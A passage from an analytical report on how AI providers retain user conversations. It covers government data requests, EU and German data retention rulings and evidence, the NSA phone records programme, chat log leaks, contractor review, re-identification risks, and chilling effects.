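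A company that has never received a national security demand can say so. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com and Tumblr, has reported "None" for every half-year since at least 2019. OpenAI's use of a range may therefore mean that it has received at least one demand, or that its lawyers prefer the standard wording.

The ranges can conceal a lot at larger companies. AT&T's *Transparency Report* gives 0 to 499 foreign-intelligence orders for content in the first half of 2025, but 15,000 to 15,999 targeted "customer selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers), an average of at least 30 per order. According to daily.dev's *Big Tech, Big Exposure*, Proton's total for Google, Apple and Meta almost doubled, to about 6.9 million accounts, when it included foreign-intelligence requests, which the main tables leave out.

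OpenAI and Anthropic also don't report how often a gag order stopped them from telling the user. Gag orders covered about 77% of the roughly 82,000 US requests Meta received in the first half of 2024, according to a blog post by the vendor Beatmask. If that figure is roughly right, a company's promise to notify users has little practical effect in most US cases.

Many disclosures are missing from these statistics because no government agency demanded them from the company. OpenAI handles civil requests through a separate process, so its government report doesn't include the 20 million conversations in the New York Times case. That order covered far more conversations than police could plausibly have obtained from the 84 accounts. Automattic's *Government Information Requests* also leaves out civil litigants, while Apple has separate categories for requests from private parties in the United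 States.

The reports also don't cover chats that police read on a seized phone, as in the Palisades Fire case, or data that an agency buys. The FBI has confirmed that it buys commercial location data without a warrant. An AI company can't count most of these cases because it never learns about them. It can count the users it reports to the police on its own initiative, but OpenAI's tables of government requests don't include them. A fall in the number of warrants could therefore mean that police were reading fewer chats, or only that they were getting them another way.

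### Figures that would help readers judge the benefit

The current reports mainly measure intrusion. They count how often the state asked for someone's data but do not record whether the data helped to solve a crime or protect anyone. Supporters of long retention can cite the 794 requests as hundreds of investigations that needed evidence, while critics can cite the same requests as hundreds of occasions on which the police sought access to private conversations.

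The most useful addition to these reports would be the age of the conversations requested. Suppose 130 of the 146 content requests in early 2026 sought only conversations from the previous month. With a 30-day retention limit, police would have lost very little evidence, provided they sent a preservation letter promptly. If 130 had sought older conversations, the limit would have destroyed evidence in most of the cases. OpenAI could calculate the ages from the dates on the orders, without revealing anything about a suspect.

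The type of crime and the outcome matter too. A company knows roughly what an investigation concerns if the warrant names an offence, but it would need the police to tell it whether the chats led to a charge, cleared someone or turned out to be irrelevant, and they have little incentive to do so. Even a sample of closed cases would be better than nothing, particularly if an outside researcher chose it rather than the company.

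To judge the companies' own monitoring, readers would need to know how many conversations employees read, how many alarms were false, and how many cases depended on text more than a week or a month old. Anthropic publishes some of this information. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, which is a substantial number of mistakes, but the error rate for all bans may differ because fewer than 4% of banned users appealed. Scammers with many fake accounts may not bother to appeal, and nor may innocent users who can switch to ChatGPT. Anthropic doesn't say how many bans required stored prompts. It may have based many of them on payment details, location or a classifier that checked the text as it arrived.

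The Global Network Initiative is preparing a report on how governments and others obtain AI data through legal processes, according to Abdalla. That report and OpenAI's promised Community Safety Reports may soon narrow some of the gaps. Individual examples would also help. Automattic describes some of the government requests for which it provided no information, which gives readers a much better idea of what the company refuses than a percentage does.

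Publishing more detail carries a risk when a provider receives very few requests. Anthropic received only two content requests in the second half of 2025, and a table of offences could have alerted a suspect who recognised their own case. OpenAI received 146 in six months, so it could publish the same kind of table with little risk of that.

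## What telephone and internet data retention achieved

AI companies don't publish whether the chats they hand over help to solve crimes, but courts and researchers have closely examined two older policies on communications records. From 2006, the European Union required telephone and internet companies to store data about everyone's communications. In the same years, the US government was secretly collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

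### What the 2006 Directive required

The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive, *Directive 2006/24/EC* (2006), after the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005. It introduced general data retention, a legal duty to store communications data about all users, suspected or not. Operators had to keep the data needed to establish who had contacted whom, when, for how long, with what equipment and, for mobile phones, from where. For internet access, they had to keep the user's ID, IP address and connection times.

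Each country chose a retention period between six months and two years. The stated purpose was to investigate, detect and prosecute serious crime, which each country could define for itself. Countries could postpone the internet rules up to March 2009, and sixteen did so, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The Directive prohibited operators from storing content under its rules. If our tenant had phoned a heart clinic on Monday and a housing lawyer on Tuesday, the phone company would have kept both numbers, the times and the phone's location, but nothing anyone said. Someone reading those records could still guess a good deal about the tenant.

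### How the EU's highest court changed its position

An Irish campaign group and thousands of Austrians challenged the Directive, and the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The Court reasoned that the retained records reveal people's habits, movements and relationships. It found that the Directive interfered with the rights of "practically the entire European population" (quoted in PILA's *Litigation success for Irish NGO*, 2014).

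The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that stored data could help, but they found that the Directive went much further than necessary. It covered people with no link to any crime and made no exception for confidential contacts with doctors or lawyers. It also didn't require a court or independent body to approve police access, and it gave no criteria for setting the retention period within the range of six months to two years.

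Several governments kept their national retention laws, hoping that better safeguards would make them lawful. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), which concerned Swedish and British laws, the Court ruled that countries may not make operators store everyone's location data and traffic data (who contacted whom, when and how) to fight crime, even with strict controls on access. Countries may require targeted retention, for example for people connected to a serious crime or for an area where such crimes are likely.

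The Court allowed more in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a set of French and Belgian cases. A country facing a serious and genuine threat to its national security may order operators to store everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time, subject to independent review. To fight serious crime, a country may also have operators store the IP addresses from which people connect, without limiting this to particular people. The Court considered these addresses less sensitive than other traffic data because they don't by themselves show whom someone contacted. They may also be the only way to identify someone who commits a crime online.

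Germany argued that its own law was much milder than the Directive because operators had to keep location data for only four weeks and most other traffic data for ten. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court ruled that a short retention period didn't justify storing everyone's data, because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a person's private life.

The 2024 ruling, *La Quadrature du Net II*, concerned a French agency that sends warnings to people who share films and music illegally. The Court held that countries may require general retention of IP addresses to fight any crime, provided operators keep them strictly separate from other data so that no one can combine the two to build a picture of someone's life. The police or another agency can then match an address to a name, usually without a judge's approval.

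In all these cases, the Court weighs how much the stored data reveals against the importance of the purpose, and it allows only what is strictly necessary. The current rules are roughly these:

| Data | Whose data the state may require operators to keep | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Everyone's, temporarily and with independent review | A serious, genuine threat to national security |
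| Traffic and location data | People or places chosen by objective criteria | Serious crime |
| IP addresses | Everyone's, for a limited period | Serious crime, or any crime if operators keep them strictly separate |
| Names and other subscriber details | Everyone's | Any crime |
| Data an operator already holds | People relevant to an investigation, after a preservation order | Serious crime or national security |

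The 2016 rule against storing everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime still applies but may not last. On September 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, proposed extending the 2024 approach to all traffic and location data. According to the Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), countries could then require general retention if operators kept a watertight separation between the categories of data throughout. Szpunar still concluded that the Belgian law before the Court broke EU law, partly because it didn't require this separation. His opinion isn't binding, and the judges were still deliberating when the Court published it.

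### Whether retention helped to solve crimes

Germany's experience is close to a natural experiment. Its retention law required operators to keep data for six months, and took effect in January 2008 for telephones and a year later for the internet. On March 2, 2010, the Constitutional Court annulled the law and ordered operators to delete the data.

The Federal Office of Justice commissioned the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law to find out whether this had left a gap in law enforcement. In *Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues (2011) interviewed investigators and other practitioners and examined clearance rates (the share of recorded crimes for which police identify a suspect) for particular offences from 1987 to 2010. They also compared Germany with Switzerland, which had required six months of retention for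 about ten years.

They found no sign that ending retention had affected German clearance rates, or that Switzerland systematically solved more crime. They also found no indication that retained data had prevented a terrorist attack in Germany. But many of the investigators they interviewed said they missed the data, especially for internet crimes where an IP address was the only lead.

The national totals in Germany's police crime statistics don't show an obvious effect either:

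| Year | Retention in force | Recorded crimes | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | None | 6.28 million | 55.0% |
| 2008 | Telephone | 6.11 million | 54.8% |
| 2009 | Telephone and internet | 6.05 million | 55.6% |
| 2010 | Until March 2 | 5.93 million | 56.0% |
| 2011 | None | 5.99 million | 54.7% |

These figures can't rule out a substantial benefit, though. Suppose retained data had solved 5,000 additional crimes a year. With about six million recorded crimes, the clearance rate would have risen by

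5,000 / 6,000,000 ≈ 0.08 percentage points

The rate fell by 1.3 points between 2010 and 2011, about 16 times as much. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledged this problem even for individual types of offence, because police requested traffic data in only a small share of cases.

Several other things could have hidden an effect or created a false one. From March 2008, an interim order by the Constitutional Court restricted the use of retained data to serious crimes. Operators also kept some records for billing both before the law required it and after it ended. The internet rules were in force for only 14 months, while online crime and people's willingness to report it were changing. Switzerland differs from Germany in its police and crime statistics as well as its retention law. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect on crime overall, but much weaker evidence about online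 offences.

The study was also politically controversial. *Der Spiegel* headlined its article about it "Gutachten nach Wunsch", roughly "a report made to order". The institute replied in a 2012 press release that it hadn't written the study as a favour to anyone and that the magazine had given a shortened account of events and misinterpreted them.

Evidence that retention deterred crime is even harder to find. Recorded crime in Germany fell while the law was in force, but it had been falling since 2004 and fell again in 2010. Most people probably didn't know how long their phone company kept its records, so retention is unlikely to have deterred much crime.

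### Official reviews that found a benefit

In its 2011 evaluation of the Directive, the European Commission was more favourable, concluding that retained data was valuable to criminal justice and in some cases indispensable. Authorities were making more than two million requests a year, about half of them in Poland. Poland's share probably reflects how easily its agencies could request data more than how much serious crime it had.

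The Commission reported that about 70% of requests were for data no more than three months old, and about 90% were for data no more than six months old. Data between three and six months old therefore accounted for about 20% of requests, and older data for about 10%. If a country kept data for the full two years, each of the first three months of storage would account for about 23% of requests, each of the next three for about 7%, and each of the remaining 18 for less than 1%.

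This probably understates the demand for old data, because police can't usefully request records that operators have already deleted, and many countries required operators to keep data for only six months or a year. The Commission also noted that older data mattered more in complex cases such as terrorism and organised crime. Still, stored records seem to lose value quickly as they age.

In Britain, David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, supported continued retention in *A Question of Trust* (2015). He reported that investigators had used communications data in 95% of the serious organised crime cases that prosecutors handled. This shows that police routinely use such data, but not how many of those cases would have failed without it, or how often companies would have kept the data anyway.

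Police case examples have the same weakness. If stored location data places a murder suspect near the scene and a jury convicts, the records clearly contributed. But the police might also have had a witness, DNA and a car on camera, and the phone company might have kept the records for billing anyway. Police forces understandably present their successes, but to know what retention added, a researcher would have to compare similar cases with and without the data, including cases in which police searched the records and learned nothing.

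The flat clearance rates don't disprove these examples, though. If an abuser shares images online and leaves only an IP address, the police may have no other lead, and solving the case matters to the victim even if the national average stays flat. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) considers just two or three weeks of stored IP addresses enough to identify most suspects in such cases.

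Collecting more data doesn't always help. Denmark went further than the Directive and made internet providers log samples of their customers' traffic. It abolished this requirement in 2014, after the Justice Ministry found that the police could hardly use the logs.

### The American phone records programme

The US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting domestic phone records in bulk after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and from 2006 did so under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Phone companies sent the agency records every day, and it kept them for five years. The records, like the European data, showed phone numbers, times and durations but not content. The government held the database itself, unlike in Europe.

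An analyst who suspected that a number was linked to terrorism could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those. If each number had 75 new contacts, the third step alone would reach

75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

In 2012, analysts started from fewer than 300 numbers.

After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, officials defended it by saying that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar events. That total included cases involving section 702, the separate power to collect foreigners' communications, and only 12 of the cases involved the phone records. Officials also argued that the records could quickly show whether a foreign plot had connections in the United States, and that such records might have exposed one of the September 11 hijackers while he was living in San Diego.

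The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could see classified files, tested these claims in January 2014. It asked what the phone records had added that the government didn't already know or couldn't have obtained another way. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome". In the Board's view, the records had mostly confirmed what investigators had learned elsewhere or reassured them that a plot had no American link.

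The Board found one case in which the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He wasn't planning an attack, and the Board thought that the FBI might well have found him anyway. In 2020, a federal appeals court wrote that any impression officials had given that the programme was important to the case was inconsistent with the classified record. The court held that the collection had been illegal but upheld Moalin's conviction.

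By three votes to two, the Board concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis and should end. The two dissenters objected that a programme meant to prevent rare disasters can be valuable before it has stopped one. They had a point. If the programme had a 5% chance each year of helping to prevent a major attack, the chance of seeing no success in seven years would be

0.95^7 ≈ 70%

An absence of successes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The Board's other finding is harder to rebut, because the government didn't need everyone's records if it could get the same ones by asking phone companies about particular suspects.

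In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the law didn't authorise the programme. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June, and bulk collection ended that November. From then on, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to request those linked to a particular suspect. The new system still produced 534 million records from 40 targets in 2017. It cost about $100 million over four years, and the Board later found that it had led to one significant investigation. The NSA shut it down in early 2019 after repeatedly receiving records it wasn't entitled to, and the legal authority for it expired in March 2020.

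### Attempts to bring retention back

Germany is close to reintroducing retention, but only for IP addresses. Its cabinet adopted a bill on April 22, 2026, the law firm Gleiss Lutz reported. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), the version sent to parliament in June, would require internet access providers to record, to the second, which customer had which public IP address, and to keep these records for three months. Following the Court's 2024 ruling, providers would have to store them separately from other customer data.

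The bill would also let prosecutors order telecommunications companies to preserve traffic data connected with a suspected crime for up to three months, and a court could extend the order by another three. Critics of retention have long preferred this kind of order, often called a quick freeze. In October 2024, under the previous government, the justice ministry drafted a law that relied on it instead of general retention.

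The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, welcomed the bill in June 2026. The detectives' association BDK (2025) had called an earlier draft overdue and expected it to help solve many more crimes in which an IP address is the only lead. Experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a parliamentary hearing on October 7, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. On November 16, the Pirate Party's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) urged parliament to reject it. The bill was close to adoption in early December, according to the description of *Vorratsdatenspeicherung, die Dritte* (2026), a talk by an activist from a German community network.

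AI providers wouldn't have to store anything under this bill. The retention duty applies only to companies that provide internet access, and the bill prohibits them from recording content or their customers' use of digital services such as ChatGPT under this duty. But the bill would make AI companies' own logs more useful to police. Suppose OpenAI gives German investigators the IP address behind a conversation from 60 days ago. German internet providers keep these addresses for a few days at most, so the police usually couldn't trace it. With three months of retention, they could find out whose connection it was.

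A new EU-wide law looks less likely. The European Commission consulted on one in 2025 and planned to finish its impact assessment in early 2026, with a proposal possibly following by mid-year. It still hadn't published the assessment in July, when the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), called the prospects for a law uncertain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

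TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* lists messaging apps, hosting companies, cloud storage and virtual private networks among the possible targets of such a law, but not AI services. A definition broad enough for cloud storage might also cover a chatbot that saves its users' conversations. Even then, the law would probably not require providers to keep prompts because, according to Digital Policy Alert, the consultation concerned non-content data such as subscriber details, IP addresses and device locations.

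### How far the comparison with prompts holds

Unlike the phone records, prompt logs hold content, which EU law protects more strictly. In 2014, the Court of Justice found that the Directive respected the "essence" of the right to privacy because it didn't cover content. In 2015, it ruled that giving authorities generalised access to content violates that essence. The Court would therefore almost certainly strike down an EU law that made AI companies store everyone's prompts for the police.

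The EU rulings restrict governments, however, and OpenAI chose to keep undeleted chats indefinitely without any government telling it to. The main limit is therefore the GDPR's storage limitation rule. Users can also delete a chat, use a temporary one or switch to another provider, whereas a European in 2009 could avoid retention only by not using an ordinary phone. These options make company logs less coercive, but no less revealing to whoever obtains them.

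Prompt logs also serve a different purpose from phone records, so the German clearance rates are only a limited guide to AI. Phone companies stored records for the police and didn't search them for criminals, whereas AI providers search their own logs for misuse of their own service. The log may be the only evidence of that misuse. The closest parallel is therefore an online crime that leaves only an IP address, and the case for retention is strongest for such crimes. Prompt logs could easily help catch people who misuse a model even if phone records did little to raise the overall clearance rate. But the German study should make people sceptical of any claim that keeping everyone's chats for years would noticeably reduce ordinary crime.

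Most police requests for telephone and internet data concerned recent records. The same probably holds, at least in part, for prompt logs, because most of the misuse that AI companies have described in detail lasted days or weeks. An important case could still depend on a two-year-old conversation, but a provider that wants to keep everyone's prompts for longer than a few months ought to show how often it needs the older ones.

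The IP address exception shows that the purposes of data retention can expand. In 2020, the Court of Justice allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight serious crime, and in 2024 it extended this to illegal film downloads. Something similar has happened to prompt logs. OpenAI stored conversations for its users and its own purposes, and a court then ordered it to give 20 million of them to newspapers in a copyright dispute.

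The American programme also shows that outside review can greatly reduce the number of claimed successes. Officials cited 54 cases, but a board with access to the files found only one example, and it was doubtful. No independent reviewer has examined AI companies' published investigations to determine whether a real-time classifier, payment data or a week of logs would have been enough.

AI companies could also test retention periods with a randomized experiment, which Germany never did. A provider could choose accounts at random, keep the prompts of half of them for seven days and the other half for 30, and count the confirmed cases of serious misuse in each group. It would learn more about the value of the extra 23 days than Europe learned about retention in eight years under the Directive. The provider would need a very large number of accounts, since such cases are rare, and would have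 to accept that it might miss a few in the seven-day group.

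## Harms to users from stored conversations

A provider could compare seven-day and 30-day logs and count the extra misuse it caught with the longer period. The harm to innocent users is much harder to measure, because people may never learn that a stranger has read their chats. There is good evidence of leaks and of contractors reading conversations, but much less evidence that governments have used chat logs against dissidents, migrants or people seeking abortions.

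### What people tell chatbots

Prompts reveal more than search terms partly because chatbots often end their answers with a question, and users may reply with details they hadn't planned to mention. EFF compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary. Chats can also expose other people, because users paste in a partner's messages or a colleague's emails and ask the chatbot what they mean.

By July 2025, ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, and more than 70% of consumer messages were unrelated to work, according to OpenAI figures summarised in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Claude's users do more technical work, but personal use had risen to 42% of conversations by February 2026.

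Intimate subjects make up a small share of this traffic. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection. The OpenAI study behind that figure puts health, fitness, beauty and self-care at 5.7%. At 18 billion messages a week, these shares come to

18,000,000,000 × 0.019 ≈ 340 million messages about relationships and personal reflection

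18,000,000,000 × 0.057 ≈ 1 billion messages about health and self-care

The study has no separate category for law or politics, so it offers no comparable figure for either.

The role people give a chatbot affects what they tell it. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants who treated ChatGPT as an adviser asked most often about health (20.8%) and finance (15.7%). Fewer treated it as a companion, but 24.3% of those conversations concerned mental health. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that between 55% and 64% of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were personal, and that health was prominent in all four countries. Religious questions stood out in Pakistan, where blasphemy can carry the death penalty, so some questions could put the user in danger.

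### Leaks and open databases

Companies caused most of the best-known exposures of 2025 and early 2026 themselves, by leaving a database open or letting search engines find shared chats. The security company Wiz discovered the DeepSeek database, and the news site Cybernews found the servers of Vyro AI and of two companion apps. Fast Company, Forbes, 404 Media and Wired reported the other cases:

| Service | What outsiders could read | Cause | Would deletion after 30 days have helped? |
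|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Over a million log lines, including chats; number of conversations unknown | Database without a password | No, the logs were about three weeks old at most |
| Vyro AI, 2025 | 116 GB of logs, including prompts; number of conversations unknown | Unprotected server | No, it held two to seven days of logs |
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | About 4,500 shared chats in Google results; a researcher later collected nearly 100,000 | An option to make shared chats discoverable | Only if the shared pages expired too |
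| Grok, August 2025 | More than 370,000 shared chats | Share button created pages that search engines could index | Only if the shared pages expired too |
| Chattee and GiMe, August 2025 | 43 million messages from 400,000 users | Unprotected server | Unclear |
| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | About 300 million messages from 25 million users | Misconfigured database | Probably, because it held full chat histories |
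| Bondu, an AI toy, January 2026 | More than 50,000 chats with children | Anyone with a Google account could log in | Yes, for the older chats |

None of these cases involved a break-in at the main conversation stores of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Chat & Ask AI sends its users' questions to those companies' models, but it also kept its own copy of the conversations, some of which were about suicide, so this leak would have happened even if OpenAI had deleted its copy the same day.

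Short retention helps less when a server stays open for a long time. If a company keeps logs for *T* days and leaves the server open for *W* days, an intruder who copies everything throughout obtains

*T* + *W* days of conversations

If a server were left open for 60 days, a seven-day log would expose 67 days of chats, a 30-day log 90 days, and a five-year log about 1,886 days. Cutting retention from five years to 30 days would reduce this exposure by 95%. Cutting it further to a week would reduce the remaining exposure by only about a quarter, so below 30 days, noticing the open server quickly matters more than shortening retention.

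Shared chats need a different remedy, which is to make links expire by default. Many users who created a link for a friend probably didn't realise that strangers could find it through Google. OpenAI withdrew the option to make shared chats searchable soon after the press reports, but this couldn't remove copies people had already made. Links that expired after a week would have left far fewer chats to find.

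### Contractors who read the chats

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was also hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT chats, sometimes in full, and rate the answers. The ratings are meant to improve the model, for example by making it flatter users less. This work is separate from the search for misuse, so the safety argument for storing prompts doesn't justify it.

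The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first uses a program called Privacy Filter to remove personal information, though it acknowledges that sensitive details still get through. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. A contractor rating an answer about the tenant's lease could therefore learn about the heart condition even if the tenant hadn't mentioned it in that chat.

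Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review, but only for users who have turned on the relevant setting. Google tells Gemini users about its reviewers in a notice. OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users about human review, but it pointed to a help page after publication.

A help page may not be enough to satisfy European law. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that an organisation must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them. Constantin concludes that OpenAI owed its users this information from the start. That is plausible, but the ruling didn't concern chatbots, and a regulator would have to decide whether OpenAI's notices were clear enough.

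In the United States, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI may well reply that its terms allow this, as it did in another privacy suit, which it asked a judge to dismiss in August. But users can accept a policy that mentions service providers without realizing that contractors may read their conversations about personal matters such as a divorce.

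A shorter retention period would do little to stop contractors from reading users' chats, because a contractor can see a chat within days. Asking users for permission first would help more.

### The dispute over an enzyme

Researchers have another reason to worry about who sees their chats, which may contain unpublished discoveries. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the find to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

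Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They hadn't published their findings but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes his concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

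Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts. The second statement is surprisingly broad, because since autumn 2025 Anthropic's consumer policy has allowed training on the chats of users who agree to it. Anthropic may have meant only the model that ran the search.

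According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and says he can't demonstrate it. He called the result "essentially the same finding" as his own, but thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than the company suggested. Two groups could easily have found the pattern independently. Another biologist, Seth Shipman, told the New York Times that many people in the field knew about these systems.

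The public evidence doesn't show that Mestre's chats contributed to the discovery. But he can't check, because Anthropic controls both the training data and the records of which employees opened which conversations. An independent auditor with access to both could probably settle the question. Stored chats might even help Mestre, since dated drafts could show what he knew before Anthropic's search.

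### Identifying someone without a name

Removing names from logs does not always keep users anonymous, although companies often cite it in response to these worries. In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people for researchers to study, with a number in place of each username. Within days, two New York Times reporters identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and people with her surname, and also for "numb fingers". AOL took the data down, but others had already copied it.

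AOL's numbers kept three months of each person's searches together, so the reporters could combine clues. A single chat without a user ID is safer, but a long one can contain just as many clues. Suppose the tenant lives in a city of a million people. One in 50 residents lives high up in a building without a lift, one in 200 has had a heart diagnosis in the past year, and one in 100 works for the employer the tenant mentions. If these facts are independent, the number of people who match all three is

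1,000,000 / (50 × 200 × 100) = 1

The shares are invented, and real facts often overlap, but three unremarkable details can be enough to identify someone.

In 2006, reporters had to follow such clues themselves, but language models can now automate much of that work. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit comments with up to 85% accuracy. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) used language models to match anonymous accounts to people. In the best result, the system identified 68% of the people it looked for, and nine in ten of its matches were correct. The best older method identified almost none at that level of accuracy.

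Another test used conversations with Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that Claude had conducted with professionals, after removing identifying details. Tianshi Li (2026) gave 24 of the scientists' interviews to ordinary AI models with web search. The models linked six of the interviews to particular published papers, and therefore to small groups of authors. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish under their own names. The tenant has no publications, but an angry online review of the building might make the tenant identifiable in the same way.

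Better models make it easier to re-identify people from old de-identified data. If Anthropic stores a de-identified copy for training until 2031, that copy has to resist re-identification by the models of 2031, which the company can't test today. The lawyers in the New York Times case also have 20 million de-identified chats, and the court's protective order now protects the people who wrote them more than the removal of their names does.

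### Use by governments

Governments have used other kinds of stored online records against dissidents and people seeking abortions. In 2004, Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account data that helped them identify the journalist Shi Tao, who had emailed a censorship order to a website abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. A decade later, Saudi Arabia recruited Twitter employees to look up its critics. A US jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. A warrant requirement would not have stopped him, because he worked for the company.

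In June 2022, police in Nebraska served a warrant on Meta for Facebook messages in which Jessica Burgess and her teenage daughter had discussed abortion pills. The messages dated from April, so Meta would no longer have had them on its servers if it deleted messages after 30 days. Burgess later pleaded guilty and received a two-year prison sentence.

In immigration enforcement, the clearest evidence concerns critics more than migrants. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the US Department of Homeland Security had sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas to identify account holders who criticised immigration officers or posted the officers' locations. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of them.

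No public case appears to show a government using an AI provider's logs to jail a dissident, deport a migrant or prosecute someone over an abortion. EFF cites "how to get abortion pills" and "how to protect myself at a protest" as examples of sensitive prompts to illustrate what could happen. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because gag orders hide some demands for months, intelligence demands are secret, and OpenAI doesn't publish which crimes its government requests concern. Police can also get a ChatGPT conversation with a warrant, just as they can get a Facebook message.

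Some laws reduce the risk. Since 2022, a California law has barred communications companies based there from giving records to other states' police for investigations of abortions that are legal in California. The law should help ChatGPT and Claude users if courts treat chatbots as communications services, but it doesn't bind federal agencies.

Old logs become more dangerous when the law or the government changes. The US Constitution prohibits punishing someone for an act that was legal at the time, so a new abortion ban couldn't criminalize a legal abortion from 2024. But the Supreme Court has not applied that rule to deportation, so a future government that treats certain political opinions as grounds for deportation could use an immigrant's old chats against them.

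### What people stop asking

Even if no government ever misuses chat logs, people may avoid asking lawful questions because they fear being watched. Researchers call this a chilling effect. The best-known evidence concerns what people read and searched for after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terms on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. There were 81 million in all. Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate how likely each topic was to raise privacy concerns. He then fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the disclosures, which amounts to estimating

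views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months since June 2013

where "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards. The number *c* measures the sudden change and *d* the change in the trend.

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, puts the sudden drop in views at more than 30%. That would be about 760,000 fewer views in an average month. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports a drop of nearly 30%, and a larger one for topics people had rated as more sensitive. Views had been rising before June 2013, and Penney found that they then declined for the remaining 14 months of data.

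Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker also compared Google searches for sensitive terms before and after the disclosures in an earlier study, and found a drop of about 5%. In the United States, the drop mainly affected terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. In other countries, people also searched less for personally sensitive subjects. The result from other countries is more relevant to chatbots because their users write about illness far more often than about bombs.

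Penney's 30% estimate is probably too high. The Signpost points out that he counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain part of the long decline but not a sudden drop, and Penney ran the same analysis on Wikipedia as a whole to check for general trends. The Boston Marathon bombing is a bigger problem because it happened seven weeks before the disclosures and must have sent many people to articles about terrorism, so traffic would have fallen anyway. Page views also can't show whether someone stopped reading about a subject or just read about it elsewhere. Penney defended his conclusion in a 2018 court declaration for Wikimedia's lawsuit against the NSA. A chilling effect seems likely because two studies found evidence of one, but its size and duration remain uncertain.

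A similar test is possible for chatbots. In June 2025, ChatGPT users learned that a court had ordered OpenAI to keep even deleted chats, except those from university accounts. OpenAI already sorts messages by topic, so it could check whether the share of health questions then fell among ordinary users but not at universities. Students differ from other users, and many people never heard about the order, but the comparison would still be better than anything published so far.

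The closest experiment is reported in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025). Participants talked over two sessions to a chatbot that said it would remember what they told it or to one that said it wouldn't. Those whose first session was about their emotions felt more comfortable opening up to the chatbot that would forget. This advantage disappeared when the first session was about facts. The experiment measured comfort, not what people withheld, and the participants had no reason to fear the police.

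At least one user, Mestre, said publicly in September that he would no longer use Claude at all, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), even though Anthropic had denied learning anything from his chats.

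## Ways to detect misuse while storing or seeing less

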